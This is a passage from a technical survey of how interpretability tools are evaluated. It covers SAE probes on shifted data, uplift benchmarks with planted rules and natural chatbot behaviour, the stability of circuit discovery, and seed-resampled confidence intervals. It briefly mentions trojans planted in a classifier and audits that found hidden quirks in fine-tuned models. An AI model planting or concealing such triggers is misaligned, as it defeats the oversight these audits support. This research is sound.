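Holding out a whole concept or task can test whether a probe for a broad concept, such as whether a question is answerable, works on a task it wasn't trained on. It can also test whether a method's settings suit concepts that weren't used to choose them. Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores to choose which SAEs to study and how many features to give their probes, which they acknowledge as a slight leak. They could have prevented it by making these choices on some of their 113 datasets and reporting results on the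 others.

### SAE probes on shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on SAE features of Gemma-2-9B and compared them with ordinary linear probes on the model's activations. For eight of the datasets, they also used a shifted test set of 300 examples. Three of these test sets were in another language, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The other two were harder versions of a grammar task and a task on whether one text follows from another. The SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary ones on the shifted data.

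In one task, a single SAE feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. An English test set could not distinguish a description such as "mentions of living rooms" from "the English phrase 'living room'". The translations show that the first is too broad, although the second might be accurate.

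Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the probes had failed because they used irrelevant features. A language model ranked the eight features in each of three probes by relevance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so most of the problem seems to be that the relevant features respond too narrowly. The comparison covered only eight shifted datasets, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

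Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, held out whole tasks. They studied answerability, which is whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions, to select SAE features of Gemma 2 and to train linear probes, then tested both on other kinds of question. One set asked for the result of an equation, sometimes with a variable's value missing. Another asked for the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person.

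On new SQuAD questions, the best SAE features had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the linear probes about 0.9. Neither did reliably well on other datasets. In a late layer, several SAE features and the linear probe did well on equations, but in an earlier layer they did much worse. A few SAE features did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly. The SAE features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions, which resemble SQuAD more than equations do.

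When Heindrich and colleagues searched the earlier layer using the other datasets, they found good features for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, better than the ones they had selected using SQuAD. This shows that the model's SAE contains such features, but because the search used labels from the same datasets the features were tested on, it doesn't show that anyone could have picked them out beforehand. Combining several features chosen on SQuAD improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

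Linear probes trained from different seeds pointed in very similar directions, so repeated runs would probably not have revealed these failures.

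## Tools compared with an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs

A feature description can be accurate on every corpus and still give its reader no new information. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and a tool shows that features for "income" and "debt" are active. Anyone who has read the application already knows that it mentions income and debt.

A benchmark can test whether a tool is useful by comparing an investigator who has the tool with one who doesn't. The investigator is a person or an AI agent with a question about a model, such as how it will decide the next application. In the control condition, the same investigator answers the same question with the same budget, but sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The difference between the two scores is the tool's uplift. If there is no uplift, the comparison hasn't shown that the tool is useful, even if its output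 looks sensible.

Older benchmarks used simpler versions of this control. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an image classifier, so that a trigger such as a small patch made it give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. They tested whether attribution methods highlighted the trigger in images that contained it. Most methods barely beat an edge detector, which does not use the classifier.

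In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released MIB, a benchmark that includes a test of how well tools locate causal variables, the intermediate quantities a model uses to solve a task. SAE features did no better than raw neurons. A method trained with labels did better than both, which shows that better results were possible.

### Models with a planted rule

*Pando* applies the full control to 720 language models whose decision rules are known. Each is a copy of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned to answer yes or no after reading ten fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given fields such as its brand, price and condition. In the other two, it decides whether to watch a film and whether a request violates a policy.

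The answers follow a randomly drawn decision tree. With a tree of depth 1, the answer might be yes for every used car. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* fields but contains 2^*d* − 1 tests, so one of depth 4 has 15 tests and 16 endpoints.

A third of the models learned to follow each answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used". Another third learned to give a confident reason from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation.

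The investigator is a GPT-5.1 agent that gets ten random inputs with the model's answers and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other inputs. In the tool conditions, GPT-5.1 also receives one tool's output on the same ten inputs, and everything else stays the same.

The gradient tool scores each field by how much small changes to its tokens affect the model's preference for yes over no. RelP (relevance patching) computes similar scores with modified rules for working back through the network. The logit lens converts each layer's activations into predictions of the next word. The SAE tool lists features with their descriptions, and the circuit tracer returns a graph of features leading from the input to the answer. In another condition, the agent gets no tool but sees how the model continues after "yes, because" or "no, because".

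The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent on the held-out inputs, averaged over depths and scenarios.

| Added to the ten answers | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
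| SAE features | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |

The two gradient methods helped in every column, while the SAE features and the circuit tracer did not. When the models were truthful, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. *Pando* varies the explanations because, if a model will reveal its rule when asked, an apparent gain from a tool may only mean that the investigator with the tool questioned the model better.

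### Reading the intervals

The ± values are 90% confidence intervals, calculated from the t-distribution rather than by bootstrap. Each of the 240 models in a column counts as one observation, which is the right unit because each model has its own tree and its own fine-tuning run. Treating all 21,600 held-out answers in a column as independent would have shrunk ±2.3 to about ±0.5. The intervals don't cover variation between base models, since every model started from the same Gemma.

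The intervals for the individual scores don't directly give an interval for the uplift. If the two scores were independent, RelP's uplift without explanations would be 4.7 points, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 7.8. With false explanations it would be 3.7 points, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 6.8. At the more usual 95% level, the second interval would just reach zero. The plain gradient's uplift is too small to be clear in any single column, but it is similar in all three. Averaged over the 720 models, it is 2.8 points, with an interval of about 0.9 to 4.6.

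These intervals are probably too wide, because every agent faced the same models and queries. A model that is hard to predict without a tool is usually hard to predict with one. Subtracting the two scores for each model, then computing an interval for the differences, would remove this shared variation.

### Relevant fields and fields that are merely present

RelP mainly helped the agent find the right fields. *Pando* measures this with an F1 score, which is high when the agent names most of the fields that matter and few that don't. Without explanations, RelP raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Accuracy rose less because the agent still had to work out the thresholds and the answer at each endpoint. At depth 4, ten random queries leave about half of the endpoints without an example, and even with RelP the agent's accuracy was only 60.8%.

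The tools' scores for individual fields help explain the results. In the car scenario, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores and 19% in the plain gradient's. For the logit lens, rule membership explained about 2% of the variance, while the field's identity explained 47%. Rule membership explained no more than about 2% for any of the SAE variants tested this way.

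One model's answer depends only on the car's condition, and it outputs yes for every used car. For a used BMW, RelP scored the condition highest, with the price close behind. A list of SAE features for the same car included one for describing condition, but also strongly active ones for the BMW brand and for particular car models. These features describe the prompt reasonably well, but they don't distinguish the field that decides the answer from the other fields.

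Gradients are more useful here because they measure how the output would respond to a change. An investigator without a tool could learn much the same by changing one field at a time, but *Pando* fixes the queries in advance. With three queries, RelP's advantage was about 10 points in the conditions with no explanation or a false one, and it shrank as the number of queries grew. Because the advantage depends on the number of queries, a benchmark should report it for several different numbers.

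There is also a mathematical limit on the uplift. Let Y be the model's answer to a new input X, D the queries and answers so far, V the model's explanation, and W the tool's output. For the best possible investigator,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y beyond D, V and X. If W adds 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the uplift is at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. If W only repeats the explanation, the uplift is zero. A real investigator can still benefit from a tool that adds no information, because the tool may point out something the investigator overlooked. A real investigator can also fail to use information that the tool does provide.

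### A stronger investigator and a fairer search

The agent without a tool made rather poor use of its ten answers. *Pando* also tests a simple program that draws 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit all ten answers, and predicts by majority vote. Without access to the model's internals, this program reached 78.5% for models with false explanations, almost the same as the agent with RelP at 78.7%. For models without explanations, the program reached 77.1%, against 79.7% for the agent with RelP.

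The program had an unfair advantage because it had the information that the rule was a tree and the agent did not. Even so, its result shows that much of RelP's uplift came from comparison with a weak investigator. Benchmark designers should therefore put as much effort into the control as into the tool.

Effort spent on a tool can also produce a false uplift. One of *Pando*'s developers admits that this misled them several times. They tuned prompts until a tool seemed to work on their own test examples, then found that they had looked only at the favourable part of its output, or that the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The published comparison also reports the best variant from each family of tools. This favours the tools a little, so their failures are more convincing and their successes slightly less so.

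*Pando* kept tuning and testing separate in an automated search. A coding agent tried 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours, but could score them only on car models without explanations. In that scenario, the final version beat the agent with RelP by 2.0 points. Its lead was 1.4 points on the other two scenarios and 0.8 on models with false explanations. All these differences are within the noise, but one would expect the lead to shrink like this if part of the gain came from tuning to the development models.

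### Behaviour found in real conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, released in August 2026, starts mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. It runs a model on each prompt 30 times and looks for surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find out what causes it.

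In one case, parameter names misled Gemma-3-27B when it explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly said that the result could never exceed max. After the agent renamed the parameters to *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

Each such experiment can supply a test question, which is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after it, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points, so discarding the results between the thresholds prevents many wrong labels. The false claims are hard negatives because the agent had selected each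 edit as plausible enough to try.

A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the tool conditions, it can also call one of three tools that read the model's activations, up to five times. The first tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second is a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation, and the third is an SAE. The agent may not edit the prompt or the activations, because then it could run the experiment or something close to it.

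The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, including repeats with two other models as the predicting agent.

| Predicting agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also gave no uplift on 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B, or on all 4,433 Gemma claims before quality filtering. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call. With Opus, the uplift in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% bootstrap interval included zero. These paired estimates differ slightly from the differences in the table, but the conclusion is the same.

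The paper doesn't specify what the bootstrap resampled. Up to four claims come from the same investigation and share a transcript, so resampling individual claims would make the intervals too narrow. Wider intervals would still include zero, but they would make it more plausible that the experiment missed a small benefit. A separate comparison on the 1,497 Qwen claims, between Opus and a version of Qwen trained for this task, gives a rough idea of the precision. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC was −0.021 to 0.020. If the tool comparisons are about as precise, they could easily miss an uplift of 0.01 but probably not one of 0.05.

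### Plausible output without uplift

The tools did change the agent's predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tool had mostly made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Someone who looked only at the corrected predictions would have thought the tool useful.

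In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The agent without the tool had noticed the default and predicted this correctly. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, which misleadingly suggested that Gemma chose xqc for being one.

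The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. A language model judge found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims. It found some supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the output contained a little information about which claims were true. But most of this information was already in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUC by only 0.001.

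A benchmark could add a third condition in which the agent gets real output from the tool, but for a different transcript. This would separate the effect of the tool's information from the effect of reading more text. If performance changed as much as it did with the correct output, the change would not be due to the information the tool extracted from the model.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses rather than a way of testing them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim with the same control on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Opus models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test was small, and people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions,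 which may have made the guessing easier. Still, it suggests the investigators could have thought of these causes without the tool.

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of these case studies lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally cannot tell how much evidence the tools added. The behaviour in system cards is often more sophisticated than a coding mistake, and the tools might represent it better. The questions are also often about what a model knew or believed, which editing the prompt cannot clearly answer. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable there, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive evidence.

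### Planted rules or natural behaviour

A designer who plants a rule knows the exact answer and can train hundreds of models, then compute intervals over models rather than prompts. But fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of one narrow task may produce mechanisms unlike those that form in ordinary training. The rules in *Pando* also depend on named fields that correspond to particular tokens, which suits methods that score tokens.

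The SAEs and the circuit tracer may have been at a disadvantage because they were built for the original Gemma rather than the fine-tuned copies, so they might lack features for the new rule. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning should keep the copies closer to the original, but it did not make these tools reliably better than the control. This makes the mismatch a less likely explanation for their failure but doesn't rule it out.

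Planting a behaviour can also make a benchmark too easy. In earlier auditing experiments, the same kinds of tools that failed in CHIVE clearly helped investigators find a hidden quirk in a fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning adds a concept to the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. To find a model's secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that doesn't fit the conversation. The cause of natural behaviour is more often something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

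The same explanation could account for the results in *Pando*, even though its rules are planted. All ten fields appear in every prompt, so a list of active concepts doesn't reveal which fields matter. Whether the answer is visible in the prompt may therefore be more important than whether someone planted it. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

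Natural behaviour is more varied and closer to what investigators face in practice, but its causes are known only through experiments. CHIVE can include only behaviour that a prompt edit switches on or off fairly reliably, and its filters favour clear, concrete causes. It uses the measured effect of each edit as the correct answer, not the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong. Its main tool comparison also covers only two models, however many claims it includes about each.

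A failure on planted rules is more informative than a success. A tool that adds nothing when the rule is simple and the fields are labelled probably won't do better on a harder problem, provided it was suited to the model. A tool that succeeds must still be tested for uplift on natural behaviour. RelP hasn't yet been tested this way in CHIVE, because Karvonen and colleagues compared only tools that read activations. They have released their claims, so others can run the comparison.

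## Circuits recomputed on resampled prompts

The circuit tracer in *Pando* returned a separate graph for each input. Researchers more often look for one circuit that explains a behaviour across many prompts, and they usually publish a single result. Rerunning the search on a different sample of prompts shows how much of that circuit depends on the sample.

### How circuit discovery works

Most language models consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Researchers therefore treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 32,491 edges. Circuit discovery is the search for the few edges that a task depends on.

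In the Greater-Than task, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should choose an ending above 73. The search for a circuit goes as follows:

1. Pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information, for example by changing 1973 to 1901.
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the values that each edge carries.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give one edge its value from the corrupted run. Researchers call this patching the edge.
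4. Score the edge by how much the patch changes the output, such as the probability of correct years minus that of incorrect ones.
5. Do this for every edge and many pairs of prompts, and average each edge's scores.
6. Keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, up to a chosen number, and drop any that no longer connect the input to the output.

To test the circuit, researchers run clean prompts with every edge outside it set to its corrupted value. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

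Exact patching needs at least one extra run of the model for each edge on each prompt, which is over 32 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the scores for a prompt from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes when an edge's value changes slightly. The estimated score is this rate multiplied by the difference between the edge's clean and corrupted values.

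The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate. If an edge's value goes from 2 to 5 and the output initially rises by 0.4 per unit, the estimated rise is 1.2, even if the output levels off after rising by 0.6.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). In a small model, its estimates correlated only weakly with exact scores (R² = 0.27). But on two of three tasks, EAP recovered manually identified circuits better than did ACDC, a slower method that uses exact patching. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the rate over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

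### Measuring overlap

The Jaccard index, which measured the overlap between lists of top features, can also measure the overlap between two circuits. It is then the share of their combined edges that appear in both.

Suppose one sample of prompts gives a circuit with edges *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and another gives *a*, *b*, *c*, *f* and *g*. The circuits share three of their seven distinct edges, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If the second circuit had replaced only *e*, the overlap would be 4/6, or 0.67. The overlap falls quickly because each replacement removes a shared edge and adds a new one to the total.

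An overlap figure also needs a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that EAP-IG and RelP gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, counting components rather than edges, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. By overlap alone, the method appears to matter more than the task.

### One hundred resampled datasets

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits change with the prompts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model should complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

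The whole search was rerun on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. It was also run on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, with the average circuit error in brackets.

| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
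| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Agreement | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |
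| Average | | 0.561 (0.440) | 0.790 (0.300) | 0.799 (0.150) |

The averages aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrase condition doesn't include subject–verb agreement, the task on which the Llama circuits had the highest errors. On the five task–model pairs common to all three conditions, the average overlap is 0.43 for resampled prompts, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Surprisingly, new datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled ones. A bootstrap simulates drawing fresh prompts, so circuits should vary by about the same amount under both methods if the datasets are of the same size and kind. The original and new datasets probably differed in some other way.

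Méloux and colleagues take the high error under resampling as a sign that the circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But resampling didn't cause the error, because a single Llama circuit for IOI found on the original prompts already had an error of 0.65. Instability is hard to interpret in a circuit that disagrees with its model on two thirds of prompts. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement is no more informative, because that circuit has only one edge. The clearest evidence of instability comes from Greater-Than on the Llama models and IOI on GPT-2 small, where the errors were lower and the overlap was 0.33 to 0.67.

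Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only the one-edge circuit in their own experiment meets this standard. The standard is stricter for small circuits. Two 25-edge circuits pass if they share 23 edges, but two seven-edge circuits, the size of Llama's IOI circuit, must be identical, since sharing six edges gives an overlap of 0.75.

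### Why small changes in the scores matter

Méloux and colleagues also calculated exact edge scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. For the EAP estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so the strongest edges should be in nearly every circuit. Edges near the cut-off can still change from sample to sample. Suppose the search keeps edges that score above 0.100, and one edge has a true average of 0.102 with a standard error of 0.010. That edge will miss the cut-off in about 42% of samples, so for almost half of all pairs of independent samples, it will be in one circuit but not the other.

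Better estimates of edge scores can make circuits more stable across samples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, noticed that EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step between the corrupted and clean inputs, even if an edge's value hardly changes in some of them. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the value changes. Across four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, so some of the instability comes from the tool.

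Another option is to report how often each edge appears. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on Greater-Than, 330 circuits from GPT-2 small together used only 464 of its 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in over 80% of the circuits. The searches consistently excluded most of the model and usually included the same few edges, but varied in which others they included. *CIRCUS* (2026) makes such frequencies its main result, sorting edges into a core, a group that depends on the analyst's settings, and noise.

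The corrupted prompt is one of these settings. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and the circuits changed with the amount of noise. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search for circuits without corrupted prompts by looking for gradient patterns that many paraphrases share. They still use corrupted activations to evaluate the circuits.

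### Different circuits with the same error

On Greater-Than with Llama-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19, and another gave a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one.

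Two circuits can have the same error because the edges that differ are close to the cut-off and matter little. Or the model may have several routes that carry the same information, so that any one of them is enough. This is the same non-identifiability as in the two-node network, where one node could replace the other.

Another possibility is that both circuits do almost nothing. On IOI with Llama-Instruct, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. On Greater-Than, five circuits with 10 to 23 edges all had an error of 0.20. If the error is the same whichever edges the circuit contains, an empty circuit might have that error too. A benchmark should therefore report the error of the empty circuit, with every edge corrupted, as a negative control.

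Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, provide stronger evidence that two very different circuits can perform the same task. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs IOI with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Both circuits always ranked the right name above the wrong one.

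Removing either circuit lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance. By the usual standards, each circuit looks both sufficient and necessary. Yet the second performs the task without 1,062 of the first one's edges, so the drop in accuracy from removing a circuit doesn't show that it is the only one that works. However, a search that optimises accuracy over thousands of edges might assemble a circuit that the full model doesn't normally use.

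Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They used separate sets of common and rare tokens and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but edges found with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most sets were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

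This result might have meant that the tests could not detect different mechanisms. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models, removing components confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut hides much of this. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of each selected component, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

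Sometimes the mechanism probably does differ between prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

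Running two circuits on each other's prompts is a better test than measuring their overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran this test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and circuits from one variant often failed on the other. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. This difference is too small for overlap to be a good predictor of whether a circuit will transfer.

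These findings make it hard to justify claiming to have found "the" circuit for a task. An ordinary search can support the narrower claim that certain edges are enough to reproduce this model's behaviour on the kind of prompt and form of corruption tested.

### Tests against random circuits

Before most of this work on stability, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) asked in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* whether published circuits were better than random ones. They tested four circuits found in trained models, for IOI, Greater-Than, induction (completing a repeated sequence) and docstring (completing Python documentation). They also tested two circuits built into artificial models, where the correct circuit was known.

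The test compared published circuits with random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit reached a chosen size. A published circuit passed if the results showed, at the 5% significance level, that it matched the full model better than at least 90% of random circuits would. With 100 random circuits, it had to beat at least 96, because a circuit better than exactly 90% of all random circuits would beat 96 or more only 2.4% of the time.

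Of the four circuits, those for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing a published circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from the published one, this held for every circuit except docstring.

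Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests. First, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often. Second, the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance. Third, every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge from a randomly added path.

The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the last two, the docstring circuit passed only the last, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without noticeably worsening the match with the full model.

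These tests show that the published circuits are far from random. They can't show that a circuit is unique, because both of the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found would probably outperform random circuits of the same size. The tests also start from a circuit that has already been found, so they don't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to it.

### What a bootstrap over prompts leaves out

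A bootstrap over prompts measures only the variation from the choice of prompts. The sentence templates, the type of corruption and the search settings stay the same unless the analyst varies them too. The trained model also stays the same, so the interval doesn't include variation between GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds for circuits in image classifiers. Those seeds fix the discovery tool's random choices, so the result shows that the tool is consistent on a given model, but not that separately trained models have similar circuits.

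*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked for the attention heads behind one task in a small model trained from six seeds, and its method picked a different set for each seed. For one seed it picked four heads in the first layer, and for another it picked four in late layers. In the model with the late heads, removing them lowered the task score from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the four first-layer heads instead, which the method hadn't picked for that seed, lowered it to 0.251.

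The two models may therefore be more alike than the selected heads suggest. Removing random late heads had almost no effect, but this control doesn't show whether removing any four first-layer heads would have been just as harmful. A bootstrap over prompts on either model alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

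## Confidence intervals that resample training seeds

The choice of attention heads varied between training runs in those small models. To measure how much a finding varies in this way, researchers need several trained models and a confidence interval that counts each model as one observation.

### Twenty-five versions of BERT

Most studies of BERT use the single set of weights released by its developers. A finding about those weights might hold for any BERT, or only for the run that produced them. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 BERTs with the same settings but different initial weights and orderings of the training data. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so few groups could afford to repeat this. But all 25 models are public, and anyone can run a probe on them.

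The choice of seed mattered more on hard negatives than on ordinary test data. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each BERT several times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary pairs of sentences, two of the resulting models agreed 93.6% of the time if they came from the same BERT and 90.1% if they came from different ones.

A harder set has pairs like "The judge was seen by the lawyer" and "The judge saw the lawyer", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. On this set, agreement was 88.3% for the same BERT and 81.9% for different ones, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points between BERTs. A benchmark with many hard negatives may therefore need more seeds than one that uses ordinary text.

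### The Multi-Bootstrap

An average score over 25 models has two sources of error. Another 25 training runs would produce different models, and another set of test examples would produce different scores. Sellam and colleagues' method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both:

1. Test all *S* models on the same *m* examples, and put the results in a table with one row per example and one column per model.
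2. Draw *m* rows at random with replacement.
3. Separately, draw *S* columns in the same way.
4. Compute the metric for each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average over the columns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (1,000 in their experiments). The middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval.

If a draw includes one example three times and one model twice, that model's result on that example counts six times.

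Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works when there are many seeds and many examples. The proof covers metrics that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, and they expect the result to extend to other metrics, such as AUC.

To compare two groups of models, the analyst computes the difference between their averages in step 4. In a **paired** comparison, every model in one group has a counterpart in the other, such as the same BERT after a little more training. The analyst uses the same rows and columns for both groups, so whatever a model and its counterpart have in common cancels out.

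In an **unpaired** comparison, the groups come from separate training runs. The analyst still uses the same rows for both groups but draws the columns separately. This assumes that the two groups' seed effects are unrelated. If they are positively correlated, the interval is too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

When the baseline has only one version, such as a published SAE, the Multi-Bootstrap can give an interval for the new models and show where the baseline falls relative to it. It can't show how another run of the baseline would have scored.

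### The gender-bias study

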